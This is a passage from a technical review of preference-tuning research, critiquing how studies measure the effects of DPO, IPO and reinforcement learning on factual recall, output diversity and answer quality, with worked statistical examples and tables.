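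An overly strict judge could have the opposite effect. GPT-4o's instructions had no separate category for answers that get the requested fact right but add something false. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* argues that evaluators should distinguish these from correct answers with valid elaboration. The reply about the Rings of Power, for example, gives the right total, but the numbers it lists for elves, dwarves and men add up to 19 because it leaves out Sauron's own ring. If GPT-4o answered "No" or "Unsure" to such replies, wordier models would lose credit for facts they had recalled.

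Shi and colleagues ran the check only on Natural Questions with the 7B model tuned on UltraFeedback, not on TriviaQA or with the 35B model. The 7B model is closed, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the check. The authors expect other language models to behave the same way because most use a similar transformer architecture. That assumption seems less safe for this result than for others, since the length of a model's answers depends heavily on its earlier training.

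### The correlation with output length

Shi and colleagues separately tested whether models with a higher likelihood wrote longer or shorter outputs. The correlation between likelihood and average output length was −0.114 (p = 0.266) for the 7B model and 0.198 (p = 0.173) for the 35B model. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

This doesn't rule out shorter trivia answers as an explanation, because the analysis concerns outputs in general. The researchers plot the lengths next to win rates on 433 open-ended prompts. Their sample prompt asks for a description of a house for sale in about 100 to 150 words, which largely fixes the length. Two models could write equally long descriptions even if one answered the Dakar question in 1 word and the other in 26.

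A real relationship can also produce a non-significant result. The published correlations and p-values imply about 97 data points for the 7B model and 49 for the 35B model. If all of those were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the correlation with length would run from about −0.31 to 0.09 for the 7B model and from about −0.09 to 0.45 for the 35B model. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate correlation for either model.

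However, the 97 points aren't independent. Shi and colleagues tested only 18 combinations of loss and setting and recorded points every 500 steps for these plots, so many of the points must be checkpoints (saved versions) of the same run. A checkpoint at step 1,000 has had all the training of the one at step 500. With 97 independent points, a correlation of about 0.20 in either direction would be significant, but with 18 it would have to reach about 0.47.

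If the question-answering plots also combine checkpoints in this way, they have a further problem. The likelihood of preferred answers usually falls from one checkpoint to the next during DPO and IPO training, so anything else that changes steadily during training will correlate with it, whether or not one affects the other. For example, if a model became slightly wordier every 500 steps, its F1 score would fall along with the likelihood even if the model forgot nothing.

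### Whether the models memorised more

If the higher-likelihood models did recall more facts, calling this memorisation could suggest that they learned the facts during preference tuning. The training data make that unlikely. Cui and colleagues took UltraFeedback's prompts from six public collections: user conversations with chatbots, synthetic conversations and instructions, standard language tasks, and two sets of questions that test whether models repeat falsehoods or accept false premises. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

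Some of these answers will happen to contain facts needed for trivia questions. FLAN, the collection of language tasks, also includes question-answering datasets, though Cui and colleagues took only ten prompts per task from most of it. The 62,600 preferred answers average about 305 tokens each, or roughly 19 million in total, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. They seem unlikely to teach a model thousands of unrelated facts, such as who voiced Mickey Mouse.

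A likelier explanation is that the high-likelihood models changed less during tuning and so kept more of what they already knew. The mathematics of likelihood makes this plausible. Researchers often measure how far a model has moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Using the earlier notation, where π₀ is the starting model and π the tuned one:

**KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of [log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)], over answers y written by π₀**

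The KL divergence between the starting model, π₀, and a tuned model is the average log-likelihood that π₀'s own answers lose in tuning. Shi and colleagues measured something close to this, the tuned models' log-likelihood on held-out answers from UltraFeedback. All their runs with a given model shared the same π₀ and the same answers, so ranking the tuned models by log-likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by how little the answers lost. The average loss would estimate the KL divergence if π₀ had written the answers. Command R wasn't among the models that wrote them, so likelihood is only a rough guide here to how far the model drifted from π₀.

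Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that drift predicts forgetting fairly well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in how much the models forgot. On the science questions, models drifted further with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. SimPO, which trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers as DPO does, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

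Later studies found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases higher divergence came with less forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, fine-tuning on its own correct answers gave a KL divergence of 39.3 and lowered its accuracy on other tasks by 34.6 points. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence of 48.4 but a smaller loss of 28.9 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more drift was associated with more forgetting on one training dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation used only six measurements. All three studies measured forgetting on abilities such as following instructions or solving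 mathematics problems rather than on closed-book trivia, so they support the drift explanation only indirectly.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for what happened to the low-likelihood models, since a model can fail to produce a fact that is still in its parameters. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete the rest. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The first token gives away some information, but the models could also answer most of these questions without it by reasoning in their own words, which suggests that they had stored the answers.

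Under greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities can make a wrong first token more likely than the right one, and the model usually completes whatever answer it has started. Preference tuning could therefore lower a factual score by changing how answers begin, while leaving most of the stored knowledge intact.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to make every model answer in a few words, through an instruction or sample answers in the prompt, and to have a judge compare each answer's meaning with the reference. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Reasoning*. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data, reported scores for the untuned models, and found that DPO changed factual accuracy only slightly. Shi and colleagues don't discuss how their tuned models compare with the original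 Command R on these questions, so it isn't clear whether the high-likelihood models gained accuracy or the low-likelihood ones lost it.

Including the untuned model would still leave likelihood and drift hard to tell apart, since in most DPO and IPO runs a lower likelihood also means more drift. The hinge loss and the added NLL term offer a way to separate them, because with enough weight they can push the likelihood of preferred answers above its starting value. Such a model has a high likelihood but has still moved away from the starting model. The main explanations lead to different expectations:

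| Explanation of the trend | Short answers, judged by meaning | Untuned model | Models pushed above the starting likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-likelihood models answer more briefly | Trend disappears | About as accurate as the tuned models | No more accurate than the others |
| High-likelihood models have drifted less | Trend remains | At or near the top | No more accurate than the untuned model |
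| Higher likelihood itself improves factual recall | Trend remains | Below the highest-likelihood models | More accurate than the untuned model |

More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case the trend would shrink with short answers but not disappear. Researchers could avoid counting one run several times by training each setting with several random seeds and comparing only the final models.

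An easier test would be to rescore the models' existing answers with word recall, which doesn't fall when an answer gets longer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* found that word recall averaged 0.85 for correct answers and 0.23 for incorrect ones. Word recall can give too much credit to a long answer that mentions several candidates. But if Shi and colleagues' trend were much flatter with word recall than with F1, answer length would probably explain most of the F1 trend.

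## Lower likelihood and more varied outputs

In the same training runs, models that gave the preferred answers a lower likelihood usually wrote more varied text. A moderately lower likelihood also accompanied better answers to open-ended prompts, but answers got worse when the likelihood fell too far. Shi and colleagues infer that moderate diversity helps a model handle unfamiliar requests, but too much harms it. That inference depends heavily on how they measured diversity, because none of their measures compares the content of whole answers.

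### Distinct n-grams and the length correction

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. A distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Suppose a model describes two homes as "The house is bright and quiet" and "The house is small and quiet", and each word is one token. The two sentences contain 12 words, 7 of them different, so the score for single words is 7/12. The score is 7/10 for two-word sequences, 7/8 for three-word sequences, and 1 for sequences of four or five words. The average of the five scores is 0.83. Shi and colleagues, like Kirk and colleagues, measure cross-input diversity by averaging the scores for n-grams of one to five tokens.

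Longer texts get lower scores because common words keep recurring. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier: the more a child spoke, the less varied the child's language appeared to be. Their expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) score divides by a different number, the count of distinct tokens to expect if a program picked every token at random:

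**EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])**

N is the number of distinct tokens in the texts, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The table shows the effect on random text with a vocabulary of 30,000.

| Total tokens | Expected distinct tokens | Uncorrected score | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 984 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 8,504 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 28,930 | 0.29 | 1 |

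A set of 433 answers averaging about 230 tokens would be as large as the last row. At that size the correction can overshoot, because the expected number can't exceed 30,000. Doubling the length of every answer barely changes the denominator but still adds new words to the numerator. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between likelihood and output length, so this overshoot probably isn't the main reason for their diversity result.

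Liu and colleagues tested EAD on replies from ten dialogue systems, which crowdworkers rated for diversity. EAD correlated with the ratings slightly better than the uncorrected score did (0.70 against 0.67 for everyday conversations, and 0.60 against 0.56 for film dialogue). But the raters were told to judge the variety of words, so the test doesn't show whether EAD captures variety of ideas. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats EAD as a measure of vocabulary rather than of new meaning.

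EAD values from different papers may not be comparable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses the number of single tokens as V even for five-token sequences. A large set of texts can contain far more different sequences than that, so the formula can give values above 1, which the researchers cap at 1. Shi and colleagues don't state their vocabulary size, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing their own models.

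### Entropy and probability mass of the ten likeliest tokens

For per-input diversity, Shi and colleagues look at the ten tokens that the model considers most likely to come next and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

**H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₀ log₂ p₁₀)**

They describe the ten probabilities as a distribution, which suggests rescaling them to sum to 1. They also track the top-ten mass, the sum of the ten probabilities before any rescaling.

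| Probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens | Top-ten mass | Entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.72 bits |
| Ten at 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.32 bits |
| Ten at 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.32 bits |

The last two rows have the same entropy, but in the last row, half of the probability lies on tokens outside the top ten, which only the mass shows.

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of ten tokens can reach log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but Shi and colleagues write in a footnote that a uniform distribution has an entropy of 1. Dividing by 3.32 would produce that scale, but they don't mention doing so. The scale doesn't affect whether a curve rises or falls, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to copy a particular value as a limit.

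### Diversity and win probability in the training runs

For each loss, the settings that produced the lowest likelihood typically gave the highest EAD throughout training. The researchers saw this in the 7B model on both datasets and in the 35B model on the private one. As with the question-answering results, they show curves but give no correlation coefficient.

To judge quality, they used 433 prompts that included coding, step-by-step reasoning, factual questions and writing to a set length. A closed reward model scored the tuned model's answer (r₁) and a competitor's answer (r₂) to each prompt. The win probability is:

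**Win probability = σ(r₁ − r₂)**

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 points gives 0.62. A win rate instead measures how often one model beats the other, so a model that led by 0.1 points on every prompt would have a win rate of 100 per cent but a win probability of 0.52.

Win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo was highest at moderate likelihoods. A quadratic curve fitted the data better than a straight line, with a root mean square error 24.4 per cent lower for the 7B model and 25.8 per cent lower for the 35B model. The results were similar against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models.

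A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line because it has an extra parameter, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. If the true relationship were a straight line, the chance of a gain this large would be less than 1 per cent by a standard F-test, even if the 7B data amounted to only 18 independent points, one for each combination of loss and setting.

The best checkpoints also lay in the middle of the likelihood range, rather than where preferred answers were most likely and rejected ones least likely. In DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers, win probability fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch on UltraFeedback. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in win rates in summarisation, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes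 this pattern as common in direct alignment. The finding that the highest likelihood doesn't give the best results therefore looks fairly secure, at least for open-ended prompts.

### The effect of the added negative log-likelihood term

Shi and colleagues also trained the 7B model with DPO, using three values of β and four weights for the NLL term. When the term barely changed the preferred answers' likelihood, it barely changed win probability or diversity either. When it did raise the likelihood, the likelihood could still end up above the best level. Results were similar with IPO, and with the 35B model on the private dataset, where runs with similar likelihoods followed similar paths in both win probability and diversity.

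These runs are more informative than a comparison of checkpoints from one run, because the researchers changed the loss deliberately and the results still tracked the likelihood. They also suggest that a fixed weight for the added term, such as Meta's 0.2 for Llama 3, won't suit every training run. The term should help when the likelihood would otherwise fall too far, and could do harm when the likelihood is already too high. But the term also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, so the runs can't show whether likelihood, drift or diversity is responsible for the change in quality.

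### Two warning signs

The training loss does not reliably show when a model's performance has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues found that among models of the same size, neither the loss nor accuracy at ranking answer pairs was closely related to win rate. Shi and colleagues suggest tracking the entropy over the ten most likely tokens and the total probability of those tokens instead, which can both be measured without a judge.

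The first warning sign is entropy that rises and then falls. Take a position in a preferred answer where, for simplicity, only four tokens have any probability:

| Stage | Preferred token | Main rival | Two others, each | Log-probability of preferred token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.85 bits |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 2.00 bits |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | −3.91 | 0.62 bits |

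At first the model gives the preferred token a high probability, so entropy is low. As that probability falls, the alternatives become similarly likely and entropy rises. Then one alternative becomes dominant and entropy falls again, while the preferred token continues to become less likely. Shi and colleagues interpret the point where entropy starts to fall again as the moment when the model shifts from useful variety to tokens that people wouldn't choose. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, this point often coincided with the peak in win probability.

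After the turning point, EAD kept rising while entropy fell. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. That is plausible, but they don't report how the preferred token ranked among the ten or publish samples of open-ended text from these models. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect could also lower the entropy, since it moves probability to whichever token is already most likely, even if that token is a good one.

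The second sign is a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. In the hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, entropy kept rising, so the first sign never appeared, but this total fell and win probability declined.

| Experiment | Top-ten entropy | Top-ten mass |
|---|---|---|
| 7B on UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO | Rose, then fell | Not the sign reported here |
| 7B on UltraFeedback, hinge | Kept rising | Fell |
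| 7B on UltraFeedback, IPO with NLL term | Turned down in weaker runs | No fall |
| 7B on private data, all three losses | Very low in weaker runs, with some recovery | No fall |
| 35B on private data, all three losses | Fell after 500 steps in low-likelihood DPO and IPO runs | No fall |

The entropy sign appeared with both datasets and both model sizes, but the mass sign appeared only with the hinge loss on one dataset. Shi and colleagues think the hinge runs may differ because the hinge loss regularises the model in another way.

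They explain the second sign by saying that a flatter distribution makes the model more likely to pick tokens from outside the top ten, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. The decoding settings make this less likely. Suppose ten tokens have a probability of 0.05 each and another hundred have 0.005 each, so the top-ten mass is only 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top ten's share to 91 per cent, and a top-p of 0.75 then restricts sampling to those ten. The top-ten mass would have to fall severely at some positions to affect the answers that the reward model scored.

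Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, studied this kind of error in Command R itself. They gave it 15 prompts in Chinese and found that it switched to English at nine points across five answers. At those points the decoder chose among 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, and the average entropy was 1.23, compared with 0.36. In one example, the English word "called" was the third most likely token. Language mixing therefore coincided with flatter distributions, but the wrong words mostly came from the few most likely tokens. A rise in top-ten entropy may be a better warning of this problem than a fall in mass.

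### Whether diversity explains the better answers

Shi and colleagues report that diversity and quality rose together early in training, and they say that diversity improves generalisation. But during those steps the model was also learning from 62,600 comparisons what a good answer looks like. That alone should raise its win probability, and it might make the wording more varied as a side effect. Rafailov and colleagues explain a similar rise and fall by drift from the reference model, without invoking diversity.

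Shi and colleagues' test also measures overall answer quality rather than generalisation specifically. They report a single score for 433 prompts, without comparing performance on prompts like those in training with performance on different ones. Kirk and colleagues made that comparison, for example by training models to summarise Reddit posts and testing them on news articles. In their experiments, RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning but produced less diverse output, so greater diversity isn't necessary for better generalisation.

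Mistakes can also raise EAD. If the model in the earlier example had ended its second description with the Spanish word "tranquila" instead of "quiet", the average distinct score would have risen from 0.83 to 0.87. Random tokens score even higher, at about 1. Marchisio and colleagues found that stray words from the wrong language became more common when they tuned a Command R base model on English preference data. Among answers with no whole line in the wrong language, the share without such words fell from 96.2 to 90.9 per cent. A model that mixes languages more often would appear more diverse by EAD. *Evaluation of Text Generation (2020)* notes that researchers rarely use diversity measures on their own, because greater diversity can mean lower quality.

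Entropy has a different weakness, which is that it can be high even when a model varies only its wording and always gives the same answer. Imagine two models that each write 200-token stories. The first chooses between ten equally likely opening words, each of which leads to one fixed story. The second always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 100 positions. The first has an average entropy of 0.017 bits per token and the second 0.5 bits, about 30 times as much, yet only the first tells different stories. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses semantic entropy, which avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before calculating entropy.

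Entropy per token can still be a useful rough guide to how much sampled answers vary in meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports a strong association between the two, but it nearly tripled in strength after fine-tuning, so the same change in entropy can correspond to quite different changes in variety of meaning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes the two as decoupled after DPO.

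A more direct test would change only diversity. Researchers could sample from one checkpoint at several temperatures and see whether win probability rises with variety. They could also compare checkpoints that have drifted equally far from the starting model but differ in diversity. If the more diverse checkpoints didn't score higher, diversity would probably be a by-product of training rather than the reason for the better answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) draws two conclusions from Shi and colleagues' work, that higher likelihood can mean worse performance and that developers should balance likelihood against diversity. The experiments support the first conclusion much better than the second.

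### Early stopping and other suggested uses

Shi and colleagues propose that developers monitor entropy and mass during training and stop once entropy falls below a threshold. They do not specify the threshold, and a fixed one would be awkward to use because entropy is also low at the start of training. In the four-token example, a threshold of 1 bit would stop training before the first step. A rule based on the drop from the highest entropy so far would avoid this but could still stop training too early. In some 7B runs on the private dataset, entropy fell and later recovered, and win probability improved with it. Finding out how often such a rule would choose the best checkpoint requires fixing the rule in advance and testing it on new runs.

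Shi and colleagues also suggest adjusting the training itself. Developers could vary the weight of the NLL term according to entropy and mass, add noise or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to stop a few tokens from dominating, or add a term to the loss that keeps either entropy or mass from falling. They warn against constraining the model too tightly, since some tasks need a broad spread of probability. For example, when a user asks for a random number between 0 and 10, an ideal model would give all 11 numbers the same chance.

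One limitation stated in the paper is that its two models may not represent all language models. Other researchers can repeat the training on UltraFeedback with the 35B model, but the reward model and the 433 prompts are private, so they would need their own prompts and judge to check the peak in win probability.

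## What DPO and reinforcement learning do to factual recall

When a judge marks short answers by their meaning, DPO has little effect on factual recall, while reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers improves it considerably. Models also improve on facts that their training questions didn't cover, so most of the gain probably comes from facts they had already stored but rarely produced. Tuning on general preferences has raised scores on trivia questions and lowered them on some other knowledge tests.

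### Learning, keeping and reaching a fact

A model may get a factual question wrong because it never learned the fact, because later training erased it, or because it has stored the fact but doesn't recall it in response to that question. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish the facts a model has stored from those it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as stored if the model usually got either task right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article's text, two of them reversed, and the model had to pass all four. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk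 club, one question would ask for the venue and a reversed one for the band.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested, but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without written reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a fact as stored if the model passes one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all of four. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each task would score 99.8 per cent for storage and only 81 per cent for recall. The study tested finished models, so its results don't show what any one training stage did.

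### Accuracy before and after training

Yang and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. They asked the models to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible and without written reasoning. Short answers largely avoid the length problem that affects F1. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

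Yang and colleagues used TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. OpenAI built SimpleQA to be hard for the best models of 2024 (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Yang and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. This left 3,300 questions in the Natural Questions test.

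For DPO, the preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was the model's most frequent wrong answer in 16 attempts. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote five new answers to each question, and the judge gave a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
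| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| | DPO | 64.40 | 30.48 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 54.86 | 22.79 | 21.07 | 3.56 |
| | DPO | 55.62 | 23.06 | 21.28 | 3.88 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 65.85 | 36.91 | 27.48 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.39 | 21.42 | 16.96 | 4.15 |
| | DPO | 52.43 | 22.94 | 17.82 | 4.15 |
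| | Reinforcement learning | 59.94 | 34.12 | 22.27 | 3.88 |

DPO's largest effect was a gain of 3 points, for Qwen on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning added 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions and less on TriviaQA and PopQA. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as accurate on Natural Questions as the 72-billion-parameter model was without it. The larger model's score rose from 34.64 to 49.61 per cent with the same training.

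Every pair in these DPO runs contrasts a right answer with a wrong one. Pairs in ordinary preference datasets like UltraFeedback mostly differ in other ways, so the small effect of these runs may not carry over to them. The researchers describe supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers as failing to generalise, but it raised PopQA scores by 5 to 6 points, and for Qwen it nearly matched reinforcement learning.

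Some of the measured gain comes from answers becoming easier to judge. People accepted 56 of 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 64 of 100 from after it, while the Qwen judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it missed 20 per cent of the correct answers before training and only 8 per cent afterwards. Correcting Llama's Natural Questions scores for those misses gives about 37.5 and 50.3 per cent, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but most of the improvement seems real.

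### Why the reward and the starting accuracy matter

The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If one answer in five is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the correct answer gets a value of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all five are wrong, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

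This helps explain the failure on SimpleQA, where the models scored 3.6 to 5.4 per cent before training and 3.9 to 4.7 per cent afterwards. With 2,192 test questions, changes this small could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to having too few correct answers to reward. Models of this size may also never have learned many of the facts, in which case no reward could help them recall those facts.

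How the reward treats wording matters for the same reason. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches with a reference answer, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions reached 32.12 per cent, compared with 46.39 per cent when they used the judge. Correct answers in other wordings earned no reward, so many groups probably contained no rewarded answer. In the other groups, training could make a correct answer less likely because of its wording.

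### Pass@k and answers in the tail

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning moves correct answers from the low-probability tail of the model's distribution to the top. They tested this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, then for that question:

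**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Suppose training raises p from 0.03 to 0.5 for a particular question.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 16 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 64 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The gap between the trained and untrained models is large with few attempts but disappears with enough of them, because the untrained model could already produce the answer occasionally. If training had taught the model a fact it couldn't produce before, the gap would remain however many attempts the untrained model had.

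The real curves resemble the table. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained models did in 16 or 32. The trained models stayed clearly ahead up to 64 attempts, but by 256 the gap had narrowed substantially. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA and PopQA.

However, a high pass@256 doesn't prove that the untrained model had stored the fact. If the answer is a year and the model guesses evenly among 50 candidates, it has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The greedy scores are stronger evidence, since a model that was only guessing would put the right year first 2 per cent of the time.

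### Which wrong answers the training repaired

Yang and colleagues examined which failures reinforcement learning corrects. They took test questions that the untrained model got wrong under greedy decoding, sampled 128 answers to each from that model, and counted the correct ones, a measure they call accessibility. They then checked how many of these questions the trained model got right.

| Correct answers among 128 samples | Questions repaired |
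|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

Greedy decoding can give a wrong answer even when most sampled answers are correct. The right answer's probability can be split among wordings that start with different tokens, so the most likely first token can belong to a wrong answer.

The first row is the most surprising, because those facts were absent from both the samples and the training questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that some facts are stored but deeply suppressed. But a model can sometimes give an answer that never appeared in its samples, since an answer with a 1 per cent probability would be missing from 128 samples more than a quarter of the time. Some of these repairs could also be lucky guesses, or answers that the judge had wrongly rejected before training. Repairs rise steadily with accessibility, which is stronger evidence that training mostly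 promotes answers the model could already give.

Training questions in this hardest group were the most useful. They made up about 18 per cent of the data, yet models trained only on them achieved 83 per cent of the full gain on average. Models trained on the same number of easy questions, where at least 65 of the 128 samples were correct, achieved 31 per cent. During training, a model attempts each question 40 times, with five attempts in each of eight passes through the data. An answer with a steady 1 per cent probability therefore has a 33 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and each reward makes it more likely to appear again. Easy questions leave less to learn because most of the five answers in each pass already earn the same reward.

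### The importance of fresh samples

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated training facts from test facts more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA facts whose subject and answer never occurred together in a large body of text, so the model had probably never seen them. The subjects and answers of the test facts often occurred together in that text, but the model had got each fact wrong three times. The two sets also covered different kinds of relation, such as birthplaces in one and authors in the other.

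| Training method | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new samples for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, with new samples for each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO, with new samples before every update | 10.1% |

The starting score was zero by design, so a model could get a few answers right by luck on another attempt. The first row suggests that luck explains little of the improvement. All six percentages are consistent with a test of 208 questions, in which case 9.62 and 10.1 per cent would differ by one question.

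Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling from the current model matters most, and that making wrong answers less likely adds little. Yang and colleagues give more credit to the contrast between right and wrong answers. In their experiments, fine-tuning Llama on its own correct answers raised its Natural Questions score to 36.70 per cent, compared with 46.39 per cent for reinforcement learning. But they refreshed the samples just once per pass through the data, so outdated samples may explain some of the gap.

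DPO trained the model against wrong answers, but both studies suggest its results were weak because the preference pairs stayed fixed while the model changed. DPO on newly sampled pairs, as Ministral 3's developers used it, might improve recall more, though neither study tested that.

### Written reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering can also help a model recall a stored fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. They scored it by exact match and by a looser measure, in which another model extracts a single answer from the reply and a program checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. This mostly removes the effect of extra words on the score.

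| Test | Exact match, before → after | Looser measure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and the looser measure rose by 9.9, so nearly two thirds of the exact-match gain probably came from changes in the form of the answers. The improvement in recall is still substantial, and part of it carried over to Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on. On SimpleQA, the change in the looser measure wasn't statistically significant.

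Ma and Hewitt's reward also favoured exact matches, but it worked much better than Yang and colleagues' exact-match version, probably in part because it gave half credit to answers that contained the reference among other words. Ma and Hewitt's model also started with higher accuracy, so it had more correct answers to learn from.

The trained model's reasoning didn't look clearly better. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and on questions the model newly got right, it often just stated the answer earlier. This fits the idea that training made the right answer more probable without necessarily teaching the model a better way to search for it.

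Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied reasoning without further training. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Reasoning raised pass@k on both of their question sets, and the gap often widened as k grew to 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases.

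Yang and colleagues saw the gap narrow instead, which may reflect a difference in method. Reinforcement learning without reasoning mainly reorders the answers a model gives to a fixed prompt. With reasoning, the model writes different text before the answer on each attempt, and that text could make likely some answers that were almost impossible without it. But Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 100 attempts, and Yang and colleagues' trained models were also still clearly ahead at 64, so the curves may differ less than they seem.

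Gekhman and colleagues found two ways that reasoning helps. To test whether extra computation helps by itself, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse.

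The content of the reasoning helped too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Related facts seem to help the model recall the missing one. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

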